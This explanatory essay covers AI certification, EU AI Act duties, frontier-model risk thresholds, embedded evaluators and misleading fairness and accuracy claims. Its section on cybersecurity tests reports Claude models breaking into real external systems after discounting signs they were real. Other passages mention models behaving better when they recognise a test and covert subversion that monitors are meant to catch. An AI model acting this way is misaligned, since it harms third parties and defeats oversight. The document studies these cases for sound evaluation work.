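OpenAI described several layers of protection when it previewed its GPT-5.6 models: training the models to refuse prohibited requests, checking answers in real time, using signals from the user's account, giving different users different levels of access, and monitoring. OpenAI considers no single layer enough against a determined user.

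A calculation shows why the layers should include the account. Suppose three filters each stop 90% of harmful requests and fail independently, so that one request in 1,000 gets through. A user who makes 1,000 attempts then has a chance of

1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%,

of succeeding at least once. If the developer suspends the account after ten blocked requests, the chance falls to about 1%. The real figures are probably worse, because wording that fools one filter may well fool another, and the user can open a new account.

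Limits work best when the danger is clear from the request. A filter can often recognise a question about making a nerve agent, but it is much harder to judge "rank these people by reliability", which could come from a landlord, a charity or a teacher choosing a team captain. If anyone can download a model's weights, the developer cannot monitor its use at all, and a skilled user can remove the trained refusals.

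A developer can also use a policy to shift responsibility with little effort. If it forbids a use but does nothing to enforce the ban, it is only assuming that customers will comply, much as the Windows 2000 security target assumed that users would be friendly. An auditor could test enforcement by opening 50 accounts, using them to break the policy in realistic ways, and recording how many the developer finds and how quickly.

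### Testing for named severe harms

Even if nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model, it may be possible to list the worst harms it could cause. The EU takes this approach in its rules for the most capable models.

Since August 2025, the AI Act has required all providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk", a risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities and can spread widely through products built on the model. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

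Providers of these models must test them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering. The European Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its enforcement powers began in August 2026.

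The Commission's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) names four risks that signatories must always examine:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

Providers also have to look for other risks. As with residual risk under Article 9, the provider sets the criteria and decides whether the risk is acceptable, but the code usually requires independent external evaluation as well.

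The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models do not lead to a certificate. The Act does not require a CE marking, a declaration of conformity or assessment by a notified body for these models. A provider can use the code of practice to show that it complies, but only a harmonised standard would create a presumption of conformity, and none covers these duties yet.

Developers also set their own thresholds. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in the family as "High" for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, but not for the ability to improve AI. Two months later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that Astra was the first model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. These levels,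 which a buyer could misread as grades, measure how dangerous a capability is, and a higher level obliges OpenAI to add stronger safeguards.

Severe harms can reasonably be judged at the level of the model because they depend less on context than harms in hiring do. Instructions for a biological weapon, for example, are dangerous in almost any product. Specialists also know what to test for, but the work is considerable. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) describes how the biosecurity organisation SecureBio reviewed one part of a risk report by Anthropic. SecureBio received the unedited report and 110 pages of further material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 questions over two months.

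This approach misses harms outside its four categories. A model could pose no risk of catastrophe and still misread every foreign forklift licence. The harm to the 200 people who wrongly lose the chance of a warehouse job does not fall into any of the categories. The approach can therefore add to an assessment of the ranking tool but cannot replace it.

The thresholds are also open to interpretation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, considered models that do AI research in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models of July 2026 was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR had seen the private version of the report and extensive internal data, so a lack of access alone does not explain the disagreement.

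A low-risk finding may not last. According to 春夏冬, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that harm from misaligned behaviour was unlikely and accepted it, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do great damage. It gave less credit to the safeguards or the training. If METR's reasoning is right, a more capable model needs a new argument, even if the developer keeps every safeguard in place. METR also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reliably have detected a high risk.

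### A test with a false assumption about its surroundings

Testing for dangerous abilities means letting a model try dangerous things, so testers rely on a sealed environment. In 2026 several cybersecurity test environments turned out not to be sealed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems. The models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

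No certificate depended on these tests, but they are relevant here because the testers assumed, without knowing, that the environment they had was the one they intended. As with the Ariane 5 velocity limit, someone could have checked the assumption in advance. A tester can try to reach an outside address from inside the environment before the model starts, and a second person can watch the network traffic while it runs.

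The error also makes the results harder to interpret. A model in such a test is supposed to break into a practice target, but breaking into a real company is an attack. Anthropic still judged the models' behaviour misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real. Conversely, a model may recognise a test and behave better than it would in ordinary use. An assessor should therefore record what the model was told, what it could actually reach, and whether its reasoning shows that it thought it was being tested.

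### Auditing the developer's practices

An assessor needs to examine the developer as well as the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model shortly before release comes too late, because some of the most severe risks may arise while the developer is using the model internally. Other risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model and what staff do after a warning. Apollo, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, says that tests on the finished model could not have caught a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face.

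Neither an audit of a frontier developer's practices nor a management system certificate, such as Anthropic's for ISO/IEC 42001, needs a list of uses. The audit can examine particular dangers in much more depth, but both have the same basic weakness, since good procedures do not guarantee a good model. The audit also depends on the developer's cooperation unless a law compels access. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, September 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing.

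*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outsiders with deep access to confidential information check a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Four AI Assurance Levels would show how rigorous each audit was, so that audits could be compared. The levels range from a time-limited examination of a system to continuous verification with methods meant to work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditors.

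The higher levels address the kind of deception that PIP used on its auditors. But, as in the Common Criteria, a higher level means that the model was examined more thoroughly, not that it is safer. The proposal also needs standards to audit against, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that none exist yet for what evaluators inside a company should see or how they should report.

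### What the evaluators may see and publish

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, desks and access to its internal systems. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or is commercially sensitive. The evaluators see the unpublished material and publish their conclusions.

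The METR team has roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The exclusions include customer data, legally privileged material and, in most cases, the models' internal design. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove information in agreed categories, and it decides what belongs in them. METR may still say how much access it had. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights, and those in the lowest of three tiers need Anthropic's approval to publish.

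OpenAI's arrangement is more limited. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names four organisations, each with its own subject:

| Assessor | Subject |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour during OpenAI's largest run of training by reward |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating |
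| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce staff, subject to OpenAI's approval, get six weeks of access to a handful of models. Transluce can ask for more access and will report any requests OpenAI refuses. It controls its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. That is a serious gap if Apollo is right that the worst risks arise there, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings.

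Apollo's conversations with OpenAI staff are restricted too. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with an employee who is not on an approved list. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, under which Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

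Even these terms are an improvement on those for METR's (2026) evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, when OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text before publication.

The right to disclose a redaction has already proved useful. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. Readers know that evidence is missing, but they cannot check the reasoning that depends on it.

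Certification audit reports are normally confidential, so buyers seldom see them. But buyers can read the standard behind a certificate and find out whether an accreditation body has checked the certifier. Readers of frontier model evaluations can do neither, so they have to rely more on the published evidence.

Anthropic and OpenAI fear that evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). This is hard to resolve because information about a model's risk can itself be a trade secret. Reuters also reports concerns about the evaluators' independence, because the companies choose them.

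Evaluators are funded in different ways. Transluce accepts no money from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it but says that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat supports Anthropic's view, although it tested central funding together with other changes.

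### Whether any of this is conformity assessment

Conformity assessment needs an object to assess and stated requirements to assess it against. As of 2026, arrangements for assessing general-purpose models usually have a reasonably clear object, but their requirements are much less settled.

| | Object | Requirements | Limits on publication | Conformity assessment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | A developer's claims, systems and practices | The developer's claims and relevant standards | Confidential details stay private | It could be, once there are suitable standards |
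| Anthropic and METR | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safeguards | No common standard; sometimes Anthropic's own thresholds | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in agreed categories | Mostly expert evaluation |
| OpenAI's four assessors | A separate subject for each | Stated claims in Apollo's case, but no common pass mark | Redactions; for Transluce, no results on internal-only models | Apollo's work comes closest |
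| Auditors promised to the White House | The companies' internal controls, as far as the announced standards indicate | Minimum standards due by 31 January 2027 | Not settled by the announced deadlines | Not yet |

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. The ISO/IEC vocabulary allows a claim to be the object of an assessment. It calls the assessment verification when the assessor confirms that the claim is true, and validation when the assessor confirms that the claim is plausible for a particular future use. One of the four claims in the OpenAI pilot is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. An assessor could verify this claim from records if the records are complete.

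Another claim is that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. This claim would be easier to assess consistently if OpenAI promised a figure, for instance that its monitors would catch at least 95 of 100 planted attempts.

Goodfire's work is further from certification. Its main readers are OpenAI's researchers, who will use the findings to improve their models, and Mowshowitz compares it to contract work. This may well make the models safer, but a body that certifies products is not allowed to consult for its clients.

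The companies' promise to the White House could produce something more like an ordinary audit. In September 2026, they signed an accord pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so an auditor who starts on time will work the first weeks without a final standard.

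## Wording a public claim and checking someone else's

Most buyers see a phrase on a website, such as "certified ethical AI", but never an audit report or a test record, so they have to work out what evidence is behind the phrase. A careful supplier can make that much easier.

### The parts of a defensible claim

A supplier can defend a claim of this form: this version, for these users and tasks, under these conditions, met these requirements, on this evidence, at this date, with these exclusions and this residual risk. For the ranking tool, the parts might be:

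| Part | Entry for the ranking tool | What a reader might assume without it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Version 3 | The claim also covers version 4 |
| Users and tasks | Trained recruiters ranking applications for picking, packing and forklift jobs | The tool can rank people for any job |
| Conditions | One country; typed applications; 40% to 60% of applicants qualified; at most 60 rejections per recruiter per day | One recruiter can check 400 rejections by Friday |
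| Requirements | The tool shortlists qualified applicants who trained at home and abroad at rates within five percentage points of each other | The tool is fair by every measure |
| Evidence | An independent body tested 3,000 qualified applicants from each group and measured a gap of one point, give or take two | The company's own trial was independent, or the other way round |
| Date | October 2026 | Somebody has checked since |
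| Exclusions | Other occupations, choosing tenants, handwritten applications, rejections that nobody reads | Any use the company does not mention is fine |
| Residual risk | After the recruiter's reading, about 5 in 1,000 applicants still lose a chance they deserved; among those who trained abroad, about 12 in 1,000 | Nobody loses out |

Suppliers will be most tempted to leave out the residual risk. In this example, the tool misses 20% of qualified applicants in both groups, so the company can truthfully advertise equal treatment. But recruiters then rescue about 97% of the missed applicants who trained at home and only 88% of those who trained abroad. A qualified applicant who trained abroad is therefore more than four times as likely to be wrongly rejected as one who trained at home, a difference the shortlisting rates don't show.

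The full claim is too long for an advertisement. ISO/IEC Guide 51 warns that unnecessary information makes people pay less attention to the safety information they need. The company can put one sentence in the advertisement and link to the rest, as long as that sentence includes the task and the requirement. If the sentence omits either, many readers will assume the claim has its broadest meaning.

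### What to write instead of "safe"

ISO/IEC Guide 51 notes that the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards. It calls this a misunderstanding and describes being safe as protection from "recognized hazards that are likely to cause harm". This narrower meaning would not have covered the charity's unforeseen use of the tool.

ISO/IEC advise writers of standards to avoid "safe" and "safety" as descriptive adjectives when they add no useful information, and to name the objective instead where possible. For example, a "safety helmet" becomes a "protective helmet", and a "safe floor-covering" becomes a "slip resistant floor-covering". A buyer can then tell that the floor-covering is meant to prevent slipping, and has no reason to assume that it also resists fire.

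The same advice applies to advertising. Instead of "safe AI hiring", the company could write that the tool removes hidden text from applications, or that a recruiter can reverse any rejection. Guide 51 does not discuss "ethical", but that word has the same fault, and the company's value register already has better wording. "Slip resistant" doesn't specify how resistant the floor is, so the claim also needs a figure.

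Suppliers sometimes support a claim that a product is "safe" by saying that nobody has reported any harm. Guide 51 cautions that a lack of past incidents does not necessarily mean the risk is low.

### Workado's 98%

Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, brought a case against the company. Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

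According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado had not built the model behind its detector. Students in Norway built it for an undergraduate thesis on recognising machine-written academic text, then published it for anyone to use. They trained it on research abstracts, half of them by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado told customers that the training material included blog posts and Wikipedia. It promoted the detector mainly for marketing copy and other everyday writing, but never tested it on them. The students had tested the model on several kinds of text, and their results were public:

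| What the students measured | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on academic text | 98.3% |
| Best accuracy on a mix of human and AI text that was not academic | 74.5% |
| Share of the AI-written, non-academic text that the model recognised | 53.2% |

Workado advertised the 98.3%. The number was real, but it described a use that few of its customers had in mind.

The FTC was careless with a number too. When it announced the case, the FTC gave 53% as the detector's accuracy on general-purpose content, and an official said the product "did no better than a coin toss". But the 53.2% counts only texts that AI had written. Suppose the two lower figures come from the same test, with equal numbers of human and AI texts. The share x of human texts that the model classified correctly then follows from

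(53.2% + x) / 2 = 74.5%, which gives x = 95.8%.

On that assumption, the detector would wrongly flag about 4 in 100 human texts, whereas a coin toss would flag 50. The FTC's coin-toss comparison in the complaint is fair but narrower, because it concerns marketers who want to know whether a detector would catch their AI-written copy. A journalist who fears a false accusation needs the 4% figure, which appears in neither the advertisements nor the complaint.

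The FTC's *Decision and Order* lets Workado keep advertising the accuracy of its detection products, but only if it has competent and reliable evidence each time it makes or repeats such a claim. Workado must also keep a record of why its test data are appropriate "given the expected use cases", along with any tests or complaints that contradict the claim. A buyer can ask any supplier for the same records. Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to require independent testing, but it declined, so a claim that satisfies the order may rest on the company's own tests.

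### HireVue's account of its audit

HireVue sells software for video interviews and for assessing job candidates. In 2020 the consultancy ORCAA audited one use of it, ready-made assessments for early-career candidates. The software scored candidates in eight areas, such as communication and problem solving, and ranked them. The highest-ranked were interviewed, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a person reviewed the rest.

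ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) describes the audit's limits. The audit was not comprehensive and left out the custom assessments that HireVue designs around a client's own measures, such as sales. The use case it examined was not necessarily typical of HireVue's business, because ORCAA had encouraged the company to pick a challenging one. ORCAA checked whether the software predicted the scores that trained reviewers or psychometric tests would give, which does not show whether high scorers do the job well. It also relied on HireVue's account of which improvements were in place.

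In its announcement, HireVue (2021) quoted the main finding of ORCAA's audit as "[HireVue] assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues." HireVue's bracketed name replaced ORCAA's "The", which referred to the assessments it had audited, and made the finding sound as if it covered everything the company sold. HireVue did mention early-career candidates, but it called the audited use "representative", which ORCAA had said it might not be.

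The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms* (2021) reports that several publications accused HireVue of mischaracterising the audit. HireVue replied that it had been transparent because it had made the report public. That is a reasonable point, since readers could compare the announcement with the report only because HireVue had released both. The audit also helped uncover a problem. Minority candidates more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know", which the system had been setting aside for a human reviewer instead of scoring. HireVue changed this and closed the gap between groups. A company can avoid such criticism by never commissioning an audit, but that does not help its applicants.

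A claim that a product is fair should state its threshold, because suppliers can each call their products fair by different standards. HireVue tests for bias by dividing the pass rate of the lowest-scoring group by that of the highest-scoring group. With a large enough sample, it treats a result above 0.8 as showing no practically significant disadvantage. If 80% of one group pass and 65% of another, the ratio is 0.81, which HireVue would accept. The gap of 15 percentage points would exceed the ranking tool's limit of five.

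HireVue's *AI Explainability Statement* (2025) says that third parties routinely audit its tools against professional and regulatory standards. A buyer should ask which tools, which auditors and which standards. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* argues that audits alone will not make companies accountable, and calls for specific standards for what counts as an audit and for regulators to enforce them.

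### How certification bodies advertise ISO/IEC 42001

Some certification bodies exaggerate what they sell. LRQA's *ISO 42001*, SGS's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* and BSI's *AI management system certification* (2025) each describe the certificate accurately in one place and promise more in another:

| Certification body | Advertised benefit | What the body says the certificate confirms |
|---|---|---|
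| LRQA | "Ensures AI systems are safe, reliable, and perform as intended" | The client's AI management system meets the standard |
| SGS | "ensures ethical and accountable AI use" | The client's management system is "robust, compliant and future-ready" |
| BSI | "demonstrates ethical AI practices" | The client has put the management system into effect |

LRQA attributes the safety to "rigorous testing and validation processes". The client carries out those processes, and the auditors sample the records for a few days. LRQA could accurately write that certification gives a buyer reason to think the client has working procedures for testing its AI. A client that copied LRQA's stronger wording onto its own product page could break the rules against misleading use of a certificate, which LRQA has to enforce.

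Smaller firms make bolder claims. SIS Certifications' *ISO 42001 Certification for Artificial Intelligence* offers certification "in 30 Days", with an asterisk, under the promise "Ensure Safe, Ethical & Responsible AI Practices". A company that set up its procedures and got its certificate within 30 days would have little experience using those procedures. The ranking company's quarterly check on its recruiters, for example, would not yet have produced a result.

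ISO, which publishes the standard, uses similar language. On a help page, it correctly describes 42001 as a standard for management systems, but adds that organisations can use it to govern their AI while "ensuring ethical deployment".

BSI has also used more careful wording. Its newer web page, *ISO/IEC 42001*, lists the main benefits as clear responsibilities, consistent processes and independent assessment of "your AI management system". Elsewhere, BSI tells customers that the standard does not guarantee compliance with any single regulation. This wording still appeals to customers, so certification bodies do not need to exaggerate to make a sale.

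### Why weaker firms may want a seal

If a certificate is easy to get, it may appeal most to undeserving firms. A well-known company gains little from a seal because customers already trust it, while a dubious one can gain a lot for the same fee. Economists call this adverse selection. Health insurance has the same problem when it appeals most to people who expect to be ill.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, looked for this effect among websites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer. He needed to know how the sites really behaved, and took his data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. Its software gave each site's sign-up form a different email address and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed any programs the site offered on a separate virtual computer and scanned for spyware. Edelman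 compared these results with the seal issuers' membership lists for about half a million of the most popular sites:

| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's tests |
|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 (5.4%) |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 (2.5%) |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 (1.0%) |

A seal should make a visitor more confident only if trustworthy sites are more likely than untrustworthy ones to have it. Edelman found the opposite for TRUSTe, whose seal appeared on about 0.17% of the trustworthy sites and 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones. The result held when he allowed for the sites' popularity, and when he compared only sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms.

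Edelman blames weak checking. TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants reported about themselves, and it earned a fee for each site it certified but nothing for a refusal. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and had not required any member to change anything in response. He suggests that such a seal can survive because the early members were mostly reputable and visitors were slow to notice that later ones were worse. Judged by their behaviour at the time of the study, none of the 28 members from January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 members from January 2006.

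BBBOnLine, run by the Better Business Bureau, examined applicants more closely and required a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Its members did better than average, but the difference was not statistically significant, and three failures are too few to prove much. Among sites with forms or downloads, members were estimated to do worse. BBBOnLine also attracted few sites, reporting only 631 certificates in total, and later closed the programme to new applicants.

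TRUSTe (2006) disputed an earlier version of the study. TRUSTe wrote that 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. It also objected that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and sometimes wrongly rated sites as untrustworthy. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

TRUSTe's best argument was that its seal covered how a website handled personal data, not spyware in a program the site offered. If that is right, the study does not show that TRUSTe broke its own rules. It still shows that visitors should not have treated the seal as a general sign of good conduct, as Edelman thinks they did.

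The FTC (2015) alleged that between 2006 and 2013 TRUSTe skipped more than 1,000 of the annual rechecks it had promised. TRUSTe settled, and the final order prohibits it from misrepresenting its certification process.

ISO/IEC 42001 certification involves an outside audit and yearly visits, so it should be harder for a weak firm to obtain than a TRUSTe seal was. A comparison like Edelman's could show whether certified AI suppliers behave better, if somebody had good data on how their systems affect people.

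### What a buyer can still learn from a certificate

Certificates still have some value despite these cases. Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI Certification* that a certificate's main value is giving outsiders information they could not easily find themselves.

A buyer can detect some qualities only after many observations. A hospital that hires 30 nurses a year could use the ranking tool for a decade without being able to detect a five-point gap between groups, but an assessor can test thousands of applicants in a week. A buyer can never observe other qualities from outside, such as whether the company tests each release before shipping it, so somebody has to check them inside the company. Cihon and colleagues call these "Potemkin attributes", after the fake villages supposedly built to impress a Russian empress.

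The value of that information depends on who gets certified. Suppose half of all suppliers test their releases properly, and 30% of those suppliers hold a certificate, compared with 10% of the rest. A buyer who sees a certificate can then put the chance that the supplier tests properly at 75%, up from 50%. The chance stays at 50% if careless suppliers are just as likely to be certified, and falls below 50% if they are more likely to be, as with TRUSTe.

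Cihon and colleagues distinguish two ways certification can fail. A certificate may be inaccurate because the holder does not meet the criteria, or the criteria may be wrong, so that a firm can meet them without achieving the scheme's purpose. If the FTC was right about the missed rechecks, TRUSTe risked inaccurate certificates. Leaving software out of the rules was a fault in the criteria, at least for visitors who worried about spyware. To keep certificates accurate, Cihon and colleagues recommend repeated assessment by qualified, independent assessors who gather their own evidence instead of relying on the applicant's documents. They add that an assessment should not be so burdensome that good firms stay away, which may be part of what happened to BBBOnLine.

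Their paper predates ISO/IEC 42001, so it cannot show how well that scheme works. Its argument supports certificates only as answers to specific questions. A management system certificate gives a buyer some evidence about whether the company tests its releases, but an assessor cannot check whether the tool is ethical until the buyer makes that question more specific.

### The hospital checks the claim

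Suppose the company's website describes its tool as "certified ethical AI". The hospital asks for the documents behind the phrase and receives two certificates, one for the ranking tool and one for the company's management system. It compares them with its own plans:

| Question | What the hospital finds | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| What did the assessors examine? | The tool in one case, the company's procedures in the other | Only the tool's certificate is evidence about rankings |
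| Which version? | The certificate names version 3, but the company is offering version 4 | Ask what changed and who tested it |
| Which users and tasks? | Trained recruiters who rank applicants for warehouse jobs | The claim does not cover nursing |
| Under which conditions? | 40% to 60% of applicants are qualified, and recruiters read at most 60 rejections a day | Only a tenth of the hospital's foreign-trained applicants have a valid licence, so a shortlist would be much less reliable for them |
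| Which requirements? | Similar shortlisting rates for qualified applicants who trained at home and abroad | Nobody set a requirement for reading nursing licences |
| Who gathered what evidence? | An independent body tested 3,000 qualified warehouse applicants from each group | Good evidence for warehouses; ask whether the body is accredited |
| When, and is the certificate still valid? | October 2026; the certification body confirms that it is valid | No problem here |
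| What does the claim exclude? | All other occupations | The company has ruled out the hospital's use |
| What risk remains, and who accepted it? | About 5 in 1,000 warehouse applicants; the company's management | Nobody has estimated the risk for nurses |

A buyer who is short of time should read the tasks and exclusions first, which would have settled this case quickly. The conditions need more careful reading because the customer has to make sure the supplier's assumptions hold, as with the Windows 2000 certificate.

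None of this shows that the tool ranks nurses badly. The hospital could ask the company to have it assessed for nursing, or try it on past applications whose outcomes the hospital already knows. If the salesperson says the warehouse results will carry over, the hospital can ask for the reasons in writing, much as the FTC requires of Workado. It should also write the answers it relies on into the contract, including the version and the limit on rejections.

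The company could replace "certified ethical AI" with a sentence that its evidence supports:

> In October 2026, an independent body tested version 3 of our tool for ranking warehouse job applications. It found that the tool shortlists qualified applicants who trained abroad at a rate within five percentage points of the rate for those who trained at home.

Next to this, it should link to the full claim, with the conditions, exclusions and residual risk. If the company held only the management system certificate, it would have to claim less:

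> An independent body has certified that the management system we use to develop and supply our ranking tool meets ISO/IEC 42001. The certificate does not cover the tool's results.
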